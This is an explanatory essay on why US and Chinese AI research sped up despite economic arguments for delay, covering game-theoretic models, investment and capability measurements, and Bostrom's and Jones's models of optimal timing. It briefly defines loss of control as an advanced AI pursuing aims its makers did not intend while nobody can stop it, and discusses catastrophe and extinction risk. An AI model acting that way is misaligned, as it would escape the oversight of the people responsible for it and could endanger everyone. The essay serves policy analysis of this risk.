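# Why US and Chinese AI research accelerated despite the value of delay

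## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States and China sped up in the 2020s, even as many of the scientists and company heads leading it warned publicly that it could end in catastrophe. Economists' standard advice on a costly, uncertain and irreversible step is to wait until you know more. Writers in finance, game theory and international relations have offered competing explanations of why the two countries did the opposite.

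The advice to wait comes from real options theory. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an irreversible investment later, when the investor knows more. For example, an oil company with a drilling licence can wait and drill only if the oil price rises. The more the price swings, the more the right to wait is worth, because the company profits from a rise and can leave the oil in the ground after a fall. More generally, the value of delay is how much better the expected outcome becomes if somebody takes a step later instead of now.

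In *The Suicide Region* (2025), David Tan, a finance scholar at the American University of the Middle East and Macquarie University, found that the AI race did not fit this theory. Uncertainty about advanced AI is extreme, so the theory predicts delay, yet the US and China were both putting in more money and more political effort. Tan calls this "a fundamental puzzle for financial economics". Tan revised the paper in May 2026 and retitled it *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

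Rivalry alone doesn't explain the speed-up, because the theory can hold even when an investor has a rival who could get there first. Tan cites a 2002 result by the economist Helen Weeds on patent races, which shows that both firms may hold back if the uncertainty is large enough, even though the winner takes everything. Tan instead explains the speed-up by the kind of danger involved. A catastrophe would strike leader and follower alike, so waiting gives a country no protection.

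There is a puzzle only if three claims are all true: AI research sped up in both countries, delay was worth more than speed, and the people who chose speed knew this. If research did not speed up, the theory made no wrong prediction. If speed was worth more, both countries chose well. If nobody in charge believed in the danger, a bad choice would have an ordinary explanation. Every explanation therefore either denies one of the claims or shows how all three can be true.

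One could deny that delay was worth more, on the grounds that waiting would have taught too little about safety to be worthwhile. One could also accept that it was worth more but deny that presidents and chief executives knew this, because they never took the warnings seriously. Few people deny that research sped up, although Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions a related belief, common in Washington, that the two countries are in a decisive race whose winner gains a permanent advantage.

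The explanations that accept all three claims rely on an ambiguity in the word "delay". Each country may be much better off if both wait, but a country that waits alone may lose. As in Tan's model, both governments can then know that a shared delay would be better and still race, because neither can count on the other to wait.

The puzzle as Tan states it has a weakness. The irreversible step in the model is deploying a very advanced AI system, but what visibly sped up was investment and research, and a company can stop a research programme. Faster research is puzzling only if it brings deployment closer or leaves less time to prepare for it. Tan assumes that it does, and in the model the chance that the system turns out safe grows with the time before deployment. The assumption is reasonable, but someone who thinks safety research needs advanced systems to study will be less ready to accept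 it.

The claim that the actors knew also needs qualifying. Tan's evidence is a one-sentence public statement from 2023 that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories Tan lists include Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who head OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no heads of government, though Tan's model is about two governments. There is even less evidence about the Chinese leadership. The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites a recent speech in which Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control over AI, but concedes that an outsider can hardly tell how much weight to put on it.

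### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans at such work. Loss of control occurs when an advanced AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it.

Authors define these terms differently, and the differences affect their conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves "AGI" for a system that matches or beats people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, requires only that AGI can replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. Tan means a more capable system than either, one that outdoes all human researchers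 and then speeds up its own improvement, which many writers would call superintelligence.

Tan's definition is so strong that he can set the runner-up's share of the prize at roughly zero. Abraham and colleagues assume the runner-up gains something too, since a country can adopt technology invented elsewhere. Coming second is much more frightening under Tan's assumption.

Experts disagree widely about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider it implausible, while others take outcomes as severe as human extinction seriously. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will use them. So when someone says that "the danger" made delay valuable, it is fair to ask whose estimate they are using.

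### One table, four games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player is anyone who makes such a choice. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about. The payoff from racing to develop AI therefore already includes the harm from a possible catastrophe, weighted by how likely the player thinks it is.

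A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a player better than the alternatives no matter what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and a game can have more than one.

Suppose two states each choose once whether to pause or race, without seeing the other's choice. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In the table, the number for the state choosing the row comes first and its rival's second.

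| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | mutual pause: 3, 3 | pausing alone: 1, 4 |
| **State races** | racing alone: 4, 1 | mutual race: 2, 2 |

These rankings form a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival pauses, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Racing is better in both cases, which makes it the dominant strategy. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paused. The name comes from a story about two suspects questioned separately by police. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both would get lighter sentences if both kept silent than if both informed.

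The next table uses the same choices but different rankings. Each row shows how one state ranks the four outcomes, and its rival ranks them the same way. The rankings follow *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025), which lists them for a wider family of games.

| Game | Racing alone | Mutual pause | Mutual race | Pausing alone | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
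| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | both race |
| Coordination game | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | both pause, or both race |
| Deadlock | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | both race |
| Harmony | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | both pause |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game if each state ranks a mutual pause first and its own lead second, instead of the reverse. Racing is then no longer dominant, because each state does best by matching what it expects its rival to do.

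The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, tells the story behind the game's other name, the stag hunt. Hunters who surround a stag will all eat well if everyone holds position, but if one runs after a passing rabbit, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers venison, but one who doubts that the others will hold position goes for the rabbit.

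The prisoner's dilemma becomes a deadlock if both states prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause. A government would have this preference if it thought the danger was small and did not want to postpone the growth and cures it expected from AI. Racing is dominant in both games, but in a deadlock it gives both states an outcome they prefer to a mutual pause, so they have no common interest to negotiate about. Oye's example is an arms race in which the United States and the Soviet Union both prefer racing to arms control.

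In harmony, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. In Oye's example from trade, a government convinced of free trade opens its borders even if every other country keeps its own closed, so it needs no treaty. A state would have this preference about AI only if it thought racing was close to suicidal. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* analyzes a model in which only the winner's system matters, and harmony occurs there only when catastrophe is certain. At lower probabilities, a state would still rather lead, despite the risk, than have its rival lead.

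This section leaves out chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight at each other and both do worst if neither swerves, the equivalent of both states racing. Chicken suits AI poorly if a catastrophe would be shared, because a driver who swerves avoids the crash, but a state that pauses alone would still suffer the disaster its rival caused.

Every game in the table except harmony has an equilibrium in which both states race. Racing is therefore weak evidence about which game two countries are in. It counts against harmony, as long as the states understand their own interests, but it doesn't distinguish among the other three games, which have different implications. In a deadlock there is no puzzle, because neither state judged delay to be worth more than racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a mutual pause needs enforcement, since each side would gain by breaking it. In a coordination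 game, a mutual pause mostly needs assurance that the other side will pause too.

Oye repeats a warning from Harrison Wagner, another political scientist, that scholars turn too quickly to the interesting games: "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock". Writers on AI have tended to start with other games. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, then adds complications. Abraham and colleagues find a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, depending on how the shared danger compares with the prize for coming first.

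The labels "pause" and "race" also cover different choices in different models. Abraham and colleagues let a state choose between a baseline speed and a faster one that neglects risk reduction, so even their cautious state keeps building. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the cautious choice is not to build superintelligence at all. Tan's players decide when to deploy. Pacing, a middle option between full speed and a halt, means slowing the advance of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A government might reject a halt but accept pacing, and it would then face a different game under each proposal.

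### Whose interest, and who is playing

Arguments about the race often confuse what would be best for the world, what would be best for one state, and what a state actually did. The first two can conflict, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each state does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced.

People on both sides of the policy debate blur the difference between a state's interest and the world's. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by one of the researchers behind a 2026 game-theory paper on superintelligence, quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. That warning is about American interests and doesn't address whether the world would be better off. The essay replies that under some conditions a moratorium serves a state's own interest, so its supporters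 need not appeal to altruism.

Tan measures what is "best for the world" by adding up the payoffs of the two racing states, and by that measure deployment comes too early. The sum leaves out the roughly six billion other people who would share in a catastrophe, which suggests that deployment is too early by more than Tan calculates.

A payoff table cannot establish why a state raced. A model in which racing is rational shows that a rational government could have raced for that reason, but the government might instead have raced out of habit or because it never compared the alternatives. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence about budgets, timing and what officials said to each other.

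The terms "the United States" and "China" are also ambiguous, because they refer to governments in some arguments and to companies in others. Abraham and colleagues explicitly set aside firms' tactics and assume that countries guide the firms. Tan's players are also sovereign states, but Tan's evidence that they are racing combines corporate plans with government actions. The corporate evidence includes a projected $100 billion supercomputer from Microsoft and OpenAI, while the government evidence includes state backing for Chinese data centres and American export controls on chips.

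Tan acknowledges that the real race may have many players, including private firms, and argues that the result still holds because a shared catastrophe affects every pair of rivals equally. The algebra may be right, but it leaves open whose beliefs and payoffs belong in the table, and that choice can change which game is being played. Two American companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma with each other while their government and China's are in a coordination game. The US government could then slow the companies by law, but it would want to only if it expected China to hold back as well.

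## What sped up in each country and how it is measured

The first claim in the puzzle is that AI research sped up in both countries. Spending, for example, accelerates only when its growth rate rises, such as from doubling every year to tripling. If a country spends $1 billion on AI one year, $2 billion the next and $4 billion the year after, its spending is growing fast but not accelerating, because it doubles every year.

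The answer also depends on whether one measures the inputs to AI research, which are money, chips, electricity and researchers, or its output. The output that matters for the puzzle is what AI models can do, since a catastrophe would come from capable systems. Inputs and output don't always rise together. A company may spend more without getting better models if chips become more expensive, or get better models for the same money if its researchers find a better method.

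### Private investment

Private investment is the input with the best comparable figures for the two countries. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), counts venture capital, private equity and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Worldwide, this investment fell from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023. It then grew by 45% in 2024 and by 128% in 2025, when it reached $344.7 billion, and most of this acceleration was American. The 2024 amounts and the averages in the table below are calculated from Stanford HAI's totals and growth rates.

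| Private investment in AI | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly average, 2013–24 | $39.3 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 2024 | $109.9 billion | $9.4 billion |
| 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Growth in 2025 | 160.2% | 32.2% |

American companies received about nine-tenths of the worldwide increase in investment in 2025, and their total was more than seven times their average for the previous twelve years. Chinese investment in 2025 was only a quarter above China's own average for those years. It was slightly below that average in 2024, so at least one earlier year must have been above it, and the 2025 rise looks more like a recovery than the start of rapid growth.

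A few very large deals can distort a single year's investment total. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round in 2025, about 14% of the American total, but American investment would have more than doubled even without it.

More seriously, the series excludes publicly traded companies, including the large technology firms, as Our World in Data points out. When Google or Alibaba builds a data centre out of its own revenue, the private investment figure does not change. Stanford HAI reports that infrastructure spending was reaching record levels and that the major cloud providers had sped up their capital spending. Individual contracts give an idea of the scale. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing over five years from Oracle, a cloud company, starting in 2027. But a contract is only a promise to spend, and either company could run short of money before fulfilling its side.

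The revenue of AI companies also grew at a rising rate, though the rise may partly result from combining companies that grow at different speeds. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the companies building the most advanced models, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing roughly three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The combined rate can rise even if neither company accelerates, because the faster grower makes up more and more of the total.

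### Computing power, electricity and people

Oracle has contracted to provide OpenAI with 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, roughly the output of four or five large nuclear reactors. AI companies were clearly using more chips and power every year, but it is less clear whether that growth accelerated.

Anthropic's progress accelerated, but it seems that one of its main inputs, training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into making a model), did not grow any faster than before. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined the company's internal data in the autumn of 2026. It was confident that the faster progress did not come from faster growth in training compute, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi that quotes METR's findings at length.

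Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year. The country still has more AI specialists than any other.

AI systems have become an input to research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Some of the extra effort went into making models safer rather than more capable. The working time OpenAI's staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September.

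### What the models can do

The best-known measure of AI capability over time is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take when they succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a task takes humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success.

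A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work. It also doesn't mean that the agent can do half of everything a person does in two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

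METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the first rate and tenfold at the second. The best horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026. At the seven-month pace, it would have reached about seven hours.

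The 27-hour estimate is much less certain than the change of pace. METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its previous set of tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder ones. METR had also warned that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. The previous set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest.

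ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for such uncertainties. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, because the ratio between early and late horizons stays the same. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that would affect the trend but that ErnestScribbler could not test for. It would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, so the true growth would be faster than measured.

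Tasks with a clear right answer are also easier for AI than most real work. The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons, and that the gap between real work and the forecasts is growing. OpenAI's figures support the first point. In October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of a few hours rather than 27.

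The same figures still show rapid progress. In March, the agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. In October, they completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. Since they did better on tasks twice as long, their horizon on OpenAI's own work must have more than doubled in seven months. That is faster than METR's old trend, though it doesn't confirm a doubling time of 3.6 months.

METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, including models the company had not released. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence as well, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024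 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with much uncertainty.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a news article from Argentina, reports two good reasons METR gave for caution about the doubling: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. Employees' estimates in informal polls were much higher, at up to 12 times faster work with the latest model, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. A person who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait days for an experiment to finish.

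Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR has no access without the company's cooperation. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and finds the results alarming, agreed that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

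Public models alone make it less clear that Anthropic's progress accelerated. As thezvi concedes, their scores could reflect a single jump when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but the unreleased models rule out that reading.

The evidence for an earlier acceleration is more open. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found a clear speed-up in several measures in 2024, at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may not extend beyond programming and mathematics, where companies can train models more effectively because a computer can easily check the answers.

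### The gap between American and Chinese models

All the evidence from inside companies is American, so measuring China's progress means comparing released models. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) gives a widely quoted estimate that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026.

The figure comes from Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. A formula like the one used for chess ratings turns the votes into scores. The Next Web (2026) reports scores of 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of 1,464.

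That percentage means very little, because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the lead would shrink to 1.6% although no model had changed. The 39 points do have a meaning. On the standard chess formula, the chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

So voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. This lead is small, but it measures only which answer people like better. Two models may be almost equally pleasant to talk to even if one is much better at a programming task that takes a week.

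The Next Web compares the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier figures are differences in scores on standard tests, so subtracting the 2.7% from them doesn't show how much of the gap China closed. Still, it is clear enough that the gap narrowed. A reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and the two countries' models traded the lead several times over the following year, so Chinese models must have improved about as fast as American ones on this measure.

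The gap can also be measured as a delay, the number of months it takes a Chinese model to match an American one. When progress speeds up, the difference in ability grows even if the delay stays constant. Suppose Chinese models are four months behind. If time horizons double every seven months, the best American model can handle tasks 1.5 times as long as the best Chinese model can. If they double every 3.6 months, it can handle tasks more than twice as long.

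Both methods leave out models that companies have not released. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was higher than the 1.7-fold figure in the company's documentation for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. If American companies hold back more than Chinese companies do, the public comparison understates the American lead.

Another measure is the number of models each country produces. Fudan University, summarizing Stanford's data, reports 61 top-tier American models and 15 Chinese ones in 2023, then 40 and 15 in 2024. Quartz reports 50 and 30 for 2025. Chinese output doubled in that last year, while American output stayed below its 2023 level. The number of models is a poor guide to capability because it counts a modest improvement the same as a breakthrough.

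### Government money and the timing

US government spending on AI followed a different course from private investment. The table shows yearly federal spending on AI contracts, grants and similar agreements, calculated from Stanford HAI's running totals.

| Year | US federal spending on AI | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.24 billion | 53% |
| 2021 | $2.44 billion | 97% |
| 2022 | $4.00 billion | 64% |
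| 2023 | $4.87 billion | 22% |
| 2024 | $5.85 billion | 20% |

Federal spending rose every year, but its growth rate peaked in 2021 and then fell. In 2024 this spending equaled about 5% of American private investment. About two-thirds of it went to grants from the health department and the National Science Foundation, which fund research at universities and hospitals rather than the race for AGI. The Defense Department's share was roughly an eighth.

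These figures come from procurement records, so they may miss classified programmes. They also leave out government support that costs little, such as a January 2025 executive order to speed up data-centre construction on federal land.

The Chinese state plays a much larger part, but outsiders can't say exactly how large. Much of its money goes through guidance funds, which are government investment funds meant both to earn a return and to serve strategic aims. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than the $131.8 billion of private investment in Chinese AI from 2013 to 2025. Adding state money for both countries reduces the American funding lead from nearly six to one to about two and a half to one. The second ratio is rough because the periods differ and some deals may appear in both Chinese totals.

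China also had 85 large AI computing clusters with full or partial state ownership in 2025, compared with 41 in North America. These figures ignore the clusters' size, and private companies own most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity.

The estimate for the guidance funds stops in 2023 and gives no yearly amounts, so it is evidence that the Chinese state spent heavily but not that its spending accelerated. The best evidence that China sped up is therefore its models, which had caught up with the American leaders by early 2025 and kept pace for at least a year afterwards.

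In the United States, the timing suggests that companies drove the acceleration. Private investment turned upward in 2024 and rose sharply in 2025. Model capabilities accelerated in 2024 and, at Anthropic at least, again from late 2025. By then, growth in federal spending had been slowing for years. Tan's model describes two governments that choose to hurry, but the part of the acceleration with the best evidence is American, and companies and their investors paid for nearly all of it.

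## What delay is worth when there is no rival

The choice between delay and speed is easiest to judge for a single decision-maker who has no rival and could launch an advanced AI system at any time. If even that decision-maker should launch at once, it is not surprising that the United States and China raced.

### Why waiting can be worth more than acting

*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) sets out the standard theory of real options. Waiting is valuable when an investor cannot undo the investment, does not know how it will turn out, and will learn more by waiting. The usual rule, to invest if the benefits exceed the costs, leaves out the value of being able to decide later with better information, which the investor gives up by acting now. McDonald and Siegel (1982) calculated that it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

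Suppose that launching an AI system is worth 100 if the system is safe and −400 if it is not. Today there is an 80% chance that it is safe, so the expected value of launching is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0.

After another year of safety work the chance is 90%, and the expected value is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50.

A benefit that comes a year later is worth a little less, so we discount it by 5%, which leaves 47.5. Launching now is worth nothing, so the value of delay is 47.5.

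In this example the year made the system safer, but a year can also be valuable if it only brings information. Suppose the system doesn't change, but a test at the end of the year shows for certain whether it is safe. There is an 80% chance that it is safe, in which case the decision-maker launches it and gains 100. If it is unsafe, the decision-maker cancels the launch and loses nothing. The expected value is 80, or 76 after the discount, which is more than the year of safety work was worth. Waiting would still be worth 38 with a weaker test that passes every safe system but catches only half of the unsafe ones.

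The advantage of waiting disappears if any of the theory's conditions fails. If operators could shut down an unsafe system after it had done only 10 units of damage, launching now would be worth 78, slightly more than waiting for the perfect test. If everyone knew the system was safe, waiting would reduce the benefit from 100 to 95. And if a year's delay neither made the system safer nor provided new information, there would be no reason to wait.

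Delay also stops being worthwhile when the danger is small enough. Launching a system that is 99% safe is worth 95 today. Even if another year removed the danger completely, the launch would be worth only 95 after the discount. All these numbers are invented, and the hard part is finding realistic ones.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measured the potential benefits and dangers of superintelligence in years of life. Waiting is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

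The simplest version of the argument considers only two choices, launching immediately and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, Bostrom assumes, medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

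(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0).

m0 is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1 in 40) and m1 the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), while q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after. Doubling the quality of life raises the threshold only from 97% to nearly 99%. The length of life matters much more, since the threshold would be 33% if a successful launch added only 20 years to the 40 that people could otherwise expect.

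A more realistic alternative to launching now is launching later. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. If the launch comes after t years, the life expectancy of people alive today is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p(t)) / m1,

where p(t) is the risk of catastrophe at launch. The first term is the years people can expect to live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

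E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r), where r is the rate of safety progress. If safety work removes a fraction g of the risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g). The table gives the results for several rates of progress and starting risks.

| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% | Delay if risk starts at 80% |
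|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If safety work removes 1% of that risk in a year, the chance of a good outcome rises from 50% to 50.5%, a relative gain of 1%. About 2.5% of people die in the meantime, so it is better to launch at once. If safety work removes 5% of the risk, the chance rises to 52.5%, a relative gain of 5%, and waiting is worthwhile. If it removes 90% a year, waiting is well worth it, but only briefly, because the risk falls to 1% in less than two years.

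In this model, launching after a short delay can still be dangerous. With 5% progress a year, the best time to launch is when there is still a 32% chance that everyone will die.

Discounting lengthens the delays. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best delay for a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% rises from 8.8 to 15.3 years. Discounting had the opposite effect in the example with 100 and −400 because the decision-maker got nothing while waiting. In Bostrom's model, people go on living their ordinary lives while they wait, and discounting shrinks the centuries they might gain far more than the decades they might lose. At 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years and one of 40 years as about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore drops from 97% to 44%. But if life after the launch would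 be much better as well as longer, discounting makes the best launch date earlier, because impatient people want the better life soon.

Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. When he gives less weight to each additional year of life, the best delays become somewhat longer.

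The paper's later models separate the time before AGI exists from the time between its arrival and its full deployment. Once AGI exists, safety researchers can test and modify the real system, and it may help them. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress in the first weeks or months, followed by slower gains. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, or in Bostrom's words, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, developers can also keep testing the system, launching it early if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing.

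In several of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan includes speeding up research, as the United States and China did. Someone who accepted those scenarios could value delay highly and still want to reach AGI sooner.

### Objections to the timing model

Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive, so in his analysis extinction is as bad as the deaths of eight billion people, and the loss of later generations adds nothing. Many readers rejected this starting point, since most people care what happens to humanity after they die.

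Even a modest concern for later generations makes a much longer delay worthwhile. If the risk again starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching after 8.8 years gives people alive today the highest life expectancy, about 774 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for their descendants, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%.

Critics also question the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the best delay in the same case would be about 30 years instead of 9. Ordinary medicine might also slow ageing, so that fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting longer. If people knew that ageing would become 90% less deadly within five years, they could wait 50 years with fewer deaths than ten years of waiting would bring today. Critics reply that the main results should include the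 probability of such a breakthrough, which Bostrom treats as a separate scenario. They add that death may not be the worst outcome, since a few people who controlled superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else.

The 97% threshold drew the sharpest criticism. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. The model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares about the future should find the first even worse.

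According to Bostrom, the threshold is only the level of risk below which a launch would raise life expectancy, and a risk below it is not necessarily acceptable. Killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers are the same. Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply" support for any policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire in practice. For example, computing power could accumulate during the pause and make later progress more abrupt, or a temporary halt could become a permanent ban.

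The answer is fair, but it limits how much of the race the paper can explain. The short delays depend on assuming that people will live very long lives and on giving no weight to later generations. A government that shared neither assumption would have no reason to choose such short delays.

### Wealth, longer lives and future generations

The benefit of AI is smaller if it makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives. The Stanford economist Jones (2023; journal version 2024) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how long society should use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year of use.

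Society should keep using the AI as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, they should keep using it until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. If the risk were 2%, the limit would be five times. Americans are already past that, so they should not use the AI at all.

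How soon people reach the limit depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. But economists often assume that extra money loses its value faster, so that well-being approaches a ceiling however rich people get. Under a standard version of that assumption, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have run a 4% chance of extinction.

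Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society either adopts the AI and faces all the danger at once or never adopts it. With the same ceiling on well-being, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7%. An AI that raised growth to 10% would justify a risk of 5%. If it also halved death rates, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%, because the ceiling on what wealth can add to well-being does not limit the value of staying alive.

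So Jones and Bostrom agree that longer life, not wealth, could justify a large risk. An official who hopes AI will bring growth and military strength has much less reason to hurry than one who expects it to cure ageing. Jones leaves out safety progress and concedes that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. A risk below the cutoff therefore makes AI worth adopting at some point, but adopting it later might still be better.

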